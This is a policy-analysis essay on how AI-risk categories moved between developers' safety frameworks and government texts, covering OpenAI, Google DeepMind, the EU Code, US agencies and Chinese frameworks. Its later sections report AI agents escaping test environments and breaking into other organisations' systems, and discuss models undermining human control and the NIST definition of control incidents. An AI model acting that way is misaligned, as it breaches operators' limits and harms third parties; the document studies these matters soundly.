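Agenda-setting is the channel of influence most directly connected to the lists of risks. One interviewee said that Anthropic's 2023 framework and the White House pledge "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". Another described companies holding workshops for policymakers to frame which harms and risks are salient. A third thought that a focus on text and image generation had drawn officials' attention away from military use, surveillance and policing. Company frameworks have no category for any of those three subjects.

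Some interviewees called the revolving door pervasive in Congress, while two did not think it was a major issue yet. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. The interviewees' examples mostly concerned how strict the rules should be. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who helped found the developer Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have covered Mistral.

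Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They feared weak rules more than rules that kept out competitors. This fits the history of the state bills, where companies opposed some duties much more than they disputed the dangers. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, also found industry arguments that centred on the burden of regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists "regulation stifles innovation" as a dominant theme and reports a revolving door between government and industry in some cases.

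The counts show how many people mentioned a channel, but 17 interviews with a non-random sample cannot establish how much it changed policy. The study also excluded influence by groups other than companies, so it did not examine RAND's own influence or the philanthropic network that Politico had described weeks earlier. RAND, which was central to Politico's reporting, housed the research, and gifts from its supporters paid for it. Wei and colleagues disclosed this, and their findings aren't flattering to the industry.

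Lobbying has grown since the interviews. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

Academics do not always provide an outside check. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which a large majority of the computer science faculty examined had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. It also objects that a prominent policy article did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research.

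### A community of shared belief

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs and advise policymakers. *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2023) argues that people interested in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and people interested in risks to human survival have merged into one such community in AI safety. Online forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions keep it together, and its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

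A shared network of experts explains the lists better than company control does. Members at a developer and at a ministry could each propose self-replication as a danger because they had read the same papers and trusted the same people. The network also explains why critics object to more than the companies. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that attention to speculative dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Such a network, or epistemic community, can be right, and climate scientists could fit the same definition, but its members' agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

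The explanation is weakest for weapons and cyberattacks, which were official categories long before this community had influence. Even there, official bodies had ties to industry. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission whose 2021 report named AI-enabled biotechnology and cyberattacks as threats. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how his philanthropic initiative also indirectly paid the salaries of some White House science staff.

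### How to tell whether a person changed a list

Because experts are scarce, shared staff are very weak evidence that companies captured a government's list. Suppose, for illustration, that shared staff would appear in 95% of cases with capture and 85% of cases without it. Someone who initially thought capture was 50% likely would raise that to only about 53% on learning of the shared staff. If experts were plentiful, and shared staff appeared in only 20% of cases without capture, the same discovery would raise it to about 83%.

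Cases where different people produced the same list are more informative. China's 2024 framework also warns about AI-assisted weapons, and former OpenAI staff and Horizon fellows probably had no part in it. Personal ties therefore do not seem necessary for a list to include weapons, though Chinese officials may have read the same research.

The same institution can also produce very different lists. Matheny held a senior post in the White House science office until June 2022, and Schmidt's initiative was indirectly paying some of the office's staff. That October the office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is mainly about discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. The connections and funding had not made catastrophic risk the office's main subject.

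The change of American administration in January 2025 replaced many officials. That June, the Commerce Department's examples of AI risks still included cyber and weapons but not self-replication or automated AI research. These omissions could have happened because the control domains had depended on particular people, or because the new president, who had just revoked his predecessor's order, wanted a different policy. The two causes are hard to separate.

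Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in the order and to name everyone there who had advised on it. The names would add little, since RAND has already acknowledged taking part. Dated drafts with comments would be much better evidence, especially if they showed who first added self-replication or the evasion of human control to the text, and whether officials had already asked for the addition.

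## What happened when one side changed its list

Ideas could have passed between companies and governments through shared staff and funders, but those links seldom show that they did. Changes to the lists are better evidence because each has a date and an author. Between April 2025 and October 2026, both sides changed their lists, most visibly on manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control.

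### OpenAI drops persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's first framework. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), the company released o1 after rating its persuasive ability "medium", the highest rating OpenAI's rules allowed for a release.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category. In its revised framework, it wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not identify which of the five criteria they fail. Measurability seems unlikely, since the company had already scored o1. They more likely fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to undo, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can change their minds again. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work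 on standards for tracing where digital content comes from. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would replace the category with rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports mixed reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a weapon. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. The rating for o1 partly supports her concern, though nothing OpenAI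 published links that rating to the decision.

In a single revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main list and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its secondary "research categories". The EU's final Code, the most detailed official text, came twelve weeks later and still included harmful manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons.

The drafters, however, had been narrowing their own entry. Goldman and Kahn reported that members of the European Parliament were objecting to a draft that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. That draft came out before OpenAI's announcement, so the drafters cannot have been copying a published decision. OpenAI could have read the draft, but the company went much further than the drafters did. Both may simply have found disinformation hard to test.

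In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. OpenAI's decision had gone in the same direction three months earlier, so the timing fits copying. But the White House also told NIST to remove references to diversity policies and climate change, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's criteria. This makes the administration's own politics a better explanation than copying.

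### Google adds manipulation after the EU Code

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the final Code. It included the company's first capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues attributed the addition to the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. They also mentioned working with unnamed experts in industry, academia and government.

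Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) does not mention the Code. A footnote on the wider discussion behind the framework links to the British government's 2023 guide, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum. Yet several features of the text point to Brussels:

- **The steps.** Google's risk assessment runs through identification, analysis and "acceptance determination". OpenAI used the same three steps, in the same order, as headings in the document it wrote partly for the Code.
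- **The vocabulary.** Google usually writes about "severe" risk, but its rule for updating the framework refers to "systemic risk", the AI Act's term.
- **The update rule.** Google must review its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence "has been materially undermined". The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has a yearly review with nearly the same trigger.
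- **The definition of control.** Flynn and colleagues described models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. Those are the three verbs in the Code's definition of loss of control.

Any one of these could be a coincidence, but together they make it very likely that Google's staff wrote version 3.0 with the Code or a late draft of it in mind. This is unsurprising, since Google had signed the Code. The evidence is stronger for the document as a whole than for the manipulation threshold, which Google worded quite differently from the Code.

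Google's own explanation is also plausible. The company had been testing models for persuasion since 2023, two years before the threshold. In March 2026 Google DeepMind described a further experiment in which researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model steered them, explicitly or not. The researchers then measured attitudes and behaviour again. This study came too late to have caused the September change, but it shows that the company's interest in the subject went beyond compliance.

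Google recommended only modest security for models that cross its manipulation threshold, reasoning that the harm builds slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI had left persuasion out of its framework for similar reasons. Both companies signed the Code, so legal pressure alone does not explain why only Google put manipulation in its main framework.

The difference may come from how each company organises its documents. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate frameworks to meet legal requirements, but Google apparently did not. OpenAI could therefore put a heading required by the Code in a compliance document, while Google had to put it in its main framework.

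OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document on 28 May 2026, ten and a half months after the Code. The company wrote it to meet legal requirements, which is almost certainly why manipulation returned to one of its lists. OpenAI has three risk tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control but none for manipulation, although the Code calls for tiers in all four domains.

A smaller edit shows the same influence. In April 2025 OpenAI said the views of the US government and its partners, among others, might inform its choice of risks. The 2026 document repeats that passage almost word for word but adds the European Commission.

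### Other routes from the Code to company lists

Developers can also pick up the EU's list without working from the Code directly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (August 2025) is a draft that any developer may copy for free. METR, which had proposed safety frameworks to companies two years earlier, based the draft mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on its own comparison of company policies. A November version organises the assessment around the Code's four risks, including harmful manipulation.

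Even drafts of the Code seem to have had an effect, judging by NVIDIA's framework. Stelling and colleagues quote its list of "potential systemic risks": cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, and "at-scale discrimination". The EU's first draft, from November 2024, listed all four, along with loss of control and automated AI research. Discrimination is very rare in company frameworks, and NVIDIA, an American company, used both the EU's term "systemic" and the British spelling "offence". NVIDIA attributes the list to its own risk analysis, which it checked against published research. Its staff could have done that analysis and still taken the headings from the draft. If they did, discrimination is a holdover from that draft, since the EU's drafters later removed it from their required list.

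The Code wasn't the only influence on frameworks that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication in 2025. OpenAI published its new research categories, which include replication, in April, before the final Code came out. The research literature or the Code's public drafts are therefore more likely to have influenced that change than the finished text.

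### Automated AI research remains mostly a company category

By contrast, researchers and developers were the first to name automated AI research as a danger, and officials apparently accepted it later. Shevlane and colleagues listed AI development as a dangerous capability in May 2023, and Google DeepMind set thresholds for it in its first framework a year later. The American national security memorandum included it in October 2024, and the first draft of the EU Code did so in November.

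Both governments then stopped listing the subject separately. The final Code moved it under loss of control, and the Commerce Department left it out of its examples in June 2025. Neither state law lists it, and none of the main American texts of 2026 restored it as a separate domain.

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave AI self-improvement more weight. In April 2025 it split its "model autonomy" category, making self-improvement a tracked category and leaving long-range autonomy and self-replication for further research. OpenAI reasoned that self-improvement could make AI capabilities accelerate rapidly and in ways that are hard to track, and that this distinct risk needed its own tests. The change came six months after the American memorandum had told US AISI to test for much the same thing. OpenAI might have been following the US government, but it could equally have been catching up with Anthropic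 and Google DeepMind, which already had thresholds for automated AI research.

Laws may omit automated AI research because it fits their definitions of harm badly. SB 53 measures harm in deaths, injuries and dollars, and faster research does none of this harm by itself. Automated research is also hard for officials to measure. Google explains that outsiders are unlikely to push a model's research abilities harder than its own staff do, so it may rely on internal information about how fast its research is moving. Officials would largely have to ask Google for that information to know whether it had crossed its threshold, whereas they can hire biologists to test a model's advice about pathogens.

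Governments have had more effect on where companies put machine learning research in their lists of risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, merged it with misalignment nine months after the EU's Code had placed AI self-improvement under loss of control. OpenAI did the same in its compliance document six weeks later. The commentary on version 3.1 gives another reason for the merger, which is that the two risks involve similar threats and need similar safeguards. Even so, the merger made Google's list more like the EU's and less like its own earlier versions.

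Version 3.1 also cites the framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, so Google's staff may have encountered some of the state's requirements there as well as in the statute.

### Washington shortens its list and developers do not

American federal priorities changed more sharply than any company's. The October 2024 list for testing included automated AI research and malicious acts by autonomous systems, but the Commerce Department's June 2025 examples did not. A month later, the AI Action Plan asked CAISI to evaluate models for cyberattacks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan restored nuclear and radiological threats to the list, but not automated AI research.

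Developers' attention to loss of control grew after June 2025, when it should have faded if they had been following Washington. In September Google extended its safety reviews for AI research models to cover large-scale use inside the company, partly because such models might act in ways nobody intended. In April 2026 it added a warning level for models so stealthy and aware of their situation that it could not rule out their undermining human control. Version 3.0 of its framework had called its misalignment levels illustrative and attached no rule about acceptable risk to them, but version 3.1 requires Google to judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases such a model or puts it to high-risk internal use.

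The companies still had legal reasons to keep the domain, since California and EU rules both cover evasion of control. Automated AI research is a better test, because no law required a separate heading for it. Google kept its thresholds for it in 2026, and OpenAI continued to track self-improvement. They most likely did so because of their own experts' views or the expectations of competitors and researchers. When a company keeps a domain after its own government loses interest in it, that is some evidence that the company takes it seriously.

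The Commerce Department and OpenAI left nuclear weapons off their main lists within two months of each other, but there are two reasons to doubt that the department was following OpenAI. The Action Plan mentioned nuclear weapons in July, and OpenAI's reason for the change, its lack of access to classified information, does not apply to a government.

### Washington names the control incident

On 16 October 2026, the risk of losing control of AI reappeared in an American federal text in a new form. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator has imposed. "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, and "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor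 an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

The agencies separated control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from the older category of "cybersecurity incident", in which an information system is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's computers unprompted causes both. An agent that makes unauthorised payments, contacts outsiders without permission or moves machinery it should not touch may cause only a control incident.

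Unlike developers' thresholds, which concern what a model could do, a control incident is something an agent has done. It may affect nobody outside the company, whereas the state law SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a minimum amount of harm. The agencies also defined near-misses as events that did not become control incidents but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

The timing suggests that recent incidents prompted the category. The Vanguard USA quotes the trade publication CyberScoop, which noted that the guidance followed a summer in which several developers said their models had escaped from testing environments. Less than three months before the guidance, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems. A guide about agents in training and evaluation closely fits those cases.

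The government had planned to write about AI incidents before the breaches. ExecutiveGov traces the work to the July 2025 Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response guidance, and to a NIST workshop in May 2026. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The breaches probably determined which part of the plan came first and how much it focused on agents acting unprompted.

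Companies' disclosures supplied much of the evidence for the category. Companies also commented on the text as members of a NIST consortium group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, which NIST had planned for organisations that build and evaluate advanced agents. OpenAI had made a distinction similar to the federal one in May, when its compliance document described separate plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. California's law had helped to bring about that document.

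Federal officials left loss of control out of their examples in 2025, while leading developers kept it, and restored it after AI agents had breached real systems. Company frameworks alone had not changed the officials' minds, so this was not simple copying. The change is better evidence of judgement than most of the official lists, because the breaches could reasonably have altered an official's view.

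### Two Chinese frameworks

Chinese texts offer a partial check, because neither the White House nor the EU's working groups wrote them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. Version 2.0 of China's national framework followed in September. The July framework resembles a Western developer's, with warning levels and limits for severe risks, while the national one covers AI risks of all sizes.

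The laboratory's categories are very close to those of Western developers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report on tests under that framework, covers cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The first round of tests, in 2025, also included biological and chemical risks. Automated AI research is a separate category on this prominent Chinese list, though it has almost disappeared from official Western lists.

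The laboratory's own research on manipulation reports that language models can systematically shift people's opinions over a conversation of several turns. The researchers also assessed ten newly released models by having models try to reverse other models' attitudes and manipulate their votes. They propose using reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, to teach models to keep a consistent position under pressure. This would mainly protect models from being talked out of their views, whereas the EU Code and Google's threshold are about protecting people.

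The framework came out in the same month as the final Code, so neither finished text can have caused the other. But the Code's drafts had been public since November 2024, and the Shanghai team could have read them.

The Chinese government put loss of control on its list ten months before the laboratory's framework appeared, so officials cannot have taken it from that document. The 2024 edition of the national framework warned that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself and seek power over people. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

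Both texts probably drew their categories partly from the same research that influenced Western lists. Self-replication and power-seeking were established subjects in English-language work on AI safety by 2023, and in November of that year China joined the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned loss of control. The laboratory's researchers ran their own experiments, so their results are independent evidence of what models can do, but much weaker evidence that these are the right dangers to test for.

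### Who moved first

In the table, a follower is a party that made a similar change later, whether or not it was copying.

| Change | Who moved first | Who followed | After how long | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping persuasion | OpenAI, April 2025 | No government clearly did; the EU kept manipulation | Does not apply | Washington's cut to guidance on misinformation had its own political reasons |
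| Listing harmful manipulation | EU, in drafts from November 2024 and the final Code of July 2025 | Google DeepMind; OpenAI, in its compliance document | 10 weeks and 10½ months after the final Code | Google's research on persuasion since 2023 |
| Listing automated AI research separately | Researchers, May 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | US memorandum, October 2024; first EU draft, November 2024 | 17 to 18 months after the researchers | Officials and developers read the same research |
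| Grouping automated AI research with control risks | EU Code, July 2025 | Google DeepMind; OpenAI, in its compliance document | 9 months and 10½ months | Similar safeguards suit both risks |
| Omitting control and AI research from federal examples | US Commerce Department, June 2025 | No leading developer | Does not apply | EU and California rules still covered control |
| Naming control incidents | Developers, through disclosures in summer 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Under 3 months | The 2025 Action Plan had already called for guidance on AI incidents |
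| Listing loss of control in China | National framework, 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | 10 months | Both drew on international research |

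## How much independent judgement the agreement contains

Some of the texts that name the same dangers share wording or authors, and some exist only because another text required them. Their agreement may still be evidence that the dangers deserve priority, but the number of texts makes that evidence look stronger than it is.

The problem of telling whether agreement is independent is much older than AI. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and each decides independently, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. A century later the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, asked how many of them had copied their neighbours. If a custom was found in forty places, each could have developed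 it separately to meet the same need, or it could have been invented once and spread.

### Counting opinions that overlap

A standard formula estimates how many fully independent judges would supply as much evidence as a group whose members tend to make the same mistakes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Twenty judges count as 20 if *r* is 0, because one judge's mistake gives no clue to another's, and as one if *r* is 1, because they always make the same mistakes. With 20 lists of AI dangers, an *r* of 0.1 leaves about 6.9 independent opinions, and an *r* of 0.6 leaves about 1.6. Adding lists helps less and less because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 when *r* is 0.6.

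*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) credits Clemen and Winkler with working out in 1985 how to calculate the equivalent number of independent experts. The survey statistician Leslie Kish had used the same arithmetic for interviews with people who live close together and tend to give similar answers. The formula assumes that all judges are equally reliable and all pairs equally correlated, which is not true of lists of AI risks, so it gives only a rough count.

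Researchers have measured *r* for panels of AI models that grade other models' work, where an answer key shows which judges were wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the first five supplied 90% of that. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of models and prompts, worth about 2.6 votes. Judges from the same family of models had a higher correlation (0.53) than judges from different families (0.34), so a new family added more than a new prompt. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 votes even when they were unanimous.

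These values of *r* come from language models and do not carry over to officials and company staff. But the studies do show that a panel whose judgements are modestly correlated is equivalent to an independent panel less than half its size. A correlated panel can still be useful, as the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members.

Correlation also makes unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5, about once in 66. The simulation correlates the advisers' underlying scores, so its 0.2 is not quite the *r* in the formula. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell a unanimous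 mistake from a unanimous correct answer.

Nobody can calculate *r* for lists of AI dangers in this way, because there is no answer key showing which domains deserve priority. The best available guide is how the drafters formed their views. Dietrich and Spiekermann, who study group decisions, argue that the independence of opinions depends on what caused them, including who influences whom and what evidence everyone sees. Broomell and Budescu found that correlation between the pieces of information judges rely on is central to how closely the judges agree. The views of two drafters who have never met can therefore be highly correlated if both learned about self-replication from the same May 2023 paper.

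### What four lists are worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a domain deserves priority, and that any list is three times as likely to name the domain if it deserves priority as if it doesn't. The first list that names the domain multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 4, or about 43%. Four independent lists that name it multiply the original odds by 81, giving 81 to 4, or about 95%.

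If the other three lists are copies of the first, they would include the domain whether or not it deserved priority, so the chance stays at 43%. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the general result that adding exact copies of an expert does not improve accuracy. If the lists are partly independent, the formula gives a rough answer when the effective number of lists replaces the actual number.

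| Average correlation | What 20 lists are worth | What 4 lists are worth | Chance that the domain deserves priority after 4 lists name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 72% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 43% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the 20%, the factor of three or the correlation, and a reader who starts with different assumptions will get different results.

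Self-replication is close to the case in the bottom row. The companies' pledge of July 2023, the G7 code, Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act and the reporting list in the 2023 American order all include it, but the later three largely repeat the pledge's list. For a reader who starts at 20%, an estimate nearer 43% is therefore a fairer response to the four texts than the 95% they would reach by counting them as four opinions, at least until other evidence comes in.

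The same caution applies to dangers that the lists leave out. Only two of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover manipulation. Suppose that a developer names a domain 60% of the time if it deserves priority and 20% of the time if it does not, which is the same factor of three. Each omission then halves the odds that the domain deserves priority. If the twelve developers had decided independently, two mentions and ten omissions would lower the probability that manipulation deserves priority from 20% to about 0.2%. Hardly anyone should be that sure it doesn't, because one shared reason, such as the difficulty of testing for manipulation before release, could explain most of the omissions.

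### Consensus as an argument

Some authors already cite the number of matching frameworks as support for including a domain among the catastrophic risks. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, reviews developers' frameworks and finds "a strong industry-wide consensus" that CBRN is among the gravest risks. It takes this as a sign of a shared understanding that preventing the spread of CBRN knowledge is essential.

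The table of eleven organisations mixes safety frameworks with other documents, including Mistral's usage policy and NIST's risk guidance. It also includes Cohere, although METR found that Cohere's framework leaves weapons out. The bigger difficulty is that several of the organisations had signed the same pledge and six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the table does not show eleven independent judgements.

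Kumar and colleagues then used the frameworks to build the categories for their own set of 200 test questions. A later author could cite their paper as further evidence that CBRN belongs on the lists, though the paper took its categories from them. The test results do provide evidence about safeguards, because they could have come out differently. Among the ten models, the share of dangerous requests that produced an unsafe answer ranged from 2% to 96%, which shows that agreement on the name of a danger had not led to similar protection against it.

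The Frontier Model Forum also treats consensus as a reason for including its three domains, but it is more open about the basis. It concedes that developers "currently rely on limited evidence" when judging how a harm might come about and must avoid becoming too speculative. It says the list of domains may change as understanding changes.

The Forum's report also helps explain why its members agree. It lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model adds to the danger, the harm is severe, there is a credible path to it, and it may be sudden or irreversible. Four of OpenAI's five criteria are much the same. Staff at two companies who apply the same criteria to the same literature will produce similar lists even if they never discuss them. If the criteria wrongly exclude a slow harm, both lists will omit it.

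The Forum describes workshops, tabletop exercises, expert consultations and channels for developers to share information with each other. These exchanges probably improve each company's list, since a company can learn about a danger that its own staff missed, but they also make the lists less independent of each other. Experts who talk to each other may be more reliable than the same experts working alone, but an observer should then treat their conclusion as one well-informed opinion.

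### Evidence that governments gathered

Governments' agreement with developers would count for more if officials had based it on their own evidence. Besides safety institutes' tests, the main possible sources of such evidence are official threat assessments, which differ in who supplied the data.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, probably had the most evidence that companies lacked. An intelligence agency can watch what hostile states and criminal groups do with many different tools, while a developer mainly sees how people use its own models. In January 2024 the centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and in May 2025 it published a further assessment looking ahead to 2027. It combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources,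 but outsiders cannot tell how much of its judgement came from intelligence and how much from industry. The centre also covers only cybersecurity, so it could judge how serious the cyber danger was but not whether it mattered more than other AI risks.

The US Department of Homeland Security published its 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats because the 2023 executive order required a report on that subject. The order told the department to consult private AI laboratories, academics, outside evaluators of models and the Energy Department, which has its own nuclear weapons scientists. According to Kumar and colleagues, the report found that language models may reduce barriers for malicious actors, an idea already in the companies' pledge. The report may add evidence about how serious CBRN risk is, but it cannot be independent support for putting CBRN on the list, because officials had put it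 there before the study began.

The same order led to a study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The Defense Department commissioned it, and an expert committee worked mainly from published research. The committee's March 2025 report focused on specialised AI tools for biology. The committee concluded that the tools of the time could help design simple things such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch.

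This is a better sign of independent judgement than endorsement would have been. The committee separated what AI could do from what people feared it might do, and it did not depend on developers for its data. But it mostly studied a different subject from the companies' biological thresholds, which concern chatbots that coach beginners, so a government would find little support for those thresholds in the study.

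The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the broadest official backing, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Eighteen industry organisations reviewed a draft, including eight of the twelve developers in METR's comparison, but the writers had full discretion over the content and decided which comments to accept. However, the report's case on cyber risk relies partly on companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and groups linked to states are using AI tools in their operations. The developers hold the records of that use, so the panel's breadth doesn't make this evidence more independent.

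The scope of the 2026 edition also came from governments. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its writers explain this focus by citing the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. The previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Even so, the new one has chapters on jobs and on risks to human autonomy, which are not domains in the companies' frameworks. Its writers had more freedom than the drafters of a code or a pledge, and their list of risks is longer.

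### A laboratory trial of uplift

The best public evidence on whether chatbots help beginners with dangerous biology came from outside government. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer.

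The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants in both groups worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

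Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference easily explained by chance. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that the team added afterwards, pooling all the tasks, estimated a typical gain of about 1.4 times, but the plausible range ran from a reduction to a gain of 2.6 times.

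Hong and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered, because with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate, because models and their tools have improved and users are getting better at working with them. The trial also split the work into simplified steps and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

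The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which approved publication. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design, but the funders had no authority over it. They also thank staff at all six companies that belonged to the Forum in 2025 for help designing or running the trial. One of the two senior researchers works at METR, which first proposed safety frameworks.

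These ties do not make the result unreliable. The team registered its main measure before participants started, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the analysts did not know who was in which group. It is also hard to say which result the funders would have preferred, since a large effect would have justified the attention companies give to biology, while a small one makes it easier to sell capable models with fewer restrictions. The ties matter more for the choice of question than for the result. The trial measured how much models help novices because many frameworks describe that danger, and it gives no information about help for trained biologists or state programmes.

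Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected 27% of the group with models and 12% of the other group to finish the core tasks. The researchers had planned for 40.4% and 18.8%. Both sets of forecasts implied that models would more than double the success rate, and both were far too high for each group. The trial is too small to rule out a doubling, but it shows that well-informed people can agree and still be wrong about how hard laboratory work is.

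Eleven of the twelve frameworks listed biological weapons before anyone had published a trial of this size, so their agreement cannot have come from eleven measurements of what beginners do in a laboratory. It rested on the severity of a possible attack, tests of what models know, and forecasts. The first two are still good reasons to keep biological weapons in the frameworks.

### Whether the origin of a category matters

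Critics complain about the companies' influence on both the form and the content of the rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make the complaint about form. They take the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that people can use computer code to reduce the burden the law places on them, and apply it to AI safety methods.

In Yew and Judge's account, companies present the tests behind their if-then promises as rigorous science, but when lawmakers propose binding rules, the same companies say the science is too young. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the evaluation of AI risks was "nascent", and Anthropic's chief executive wrote of California's SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then invest in improving the tests, which adds to the tests' prestige, and the voluntary promises remain in place. Yew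 and Judge compare the result to the credit rating agencies that depended on fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

This argument fits the history of the state bills, in which legislators kept the framework and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. But it does not show that the lists name the wrong dangers. Yew and Judge do not claim that developers chose CBRN or cyber to suit themselves, and they accept that the methods may protect people. A warning about biological weapons can be true even if a company uses it to delay a law.

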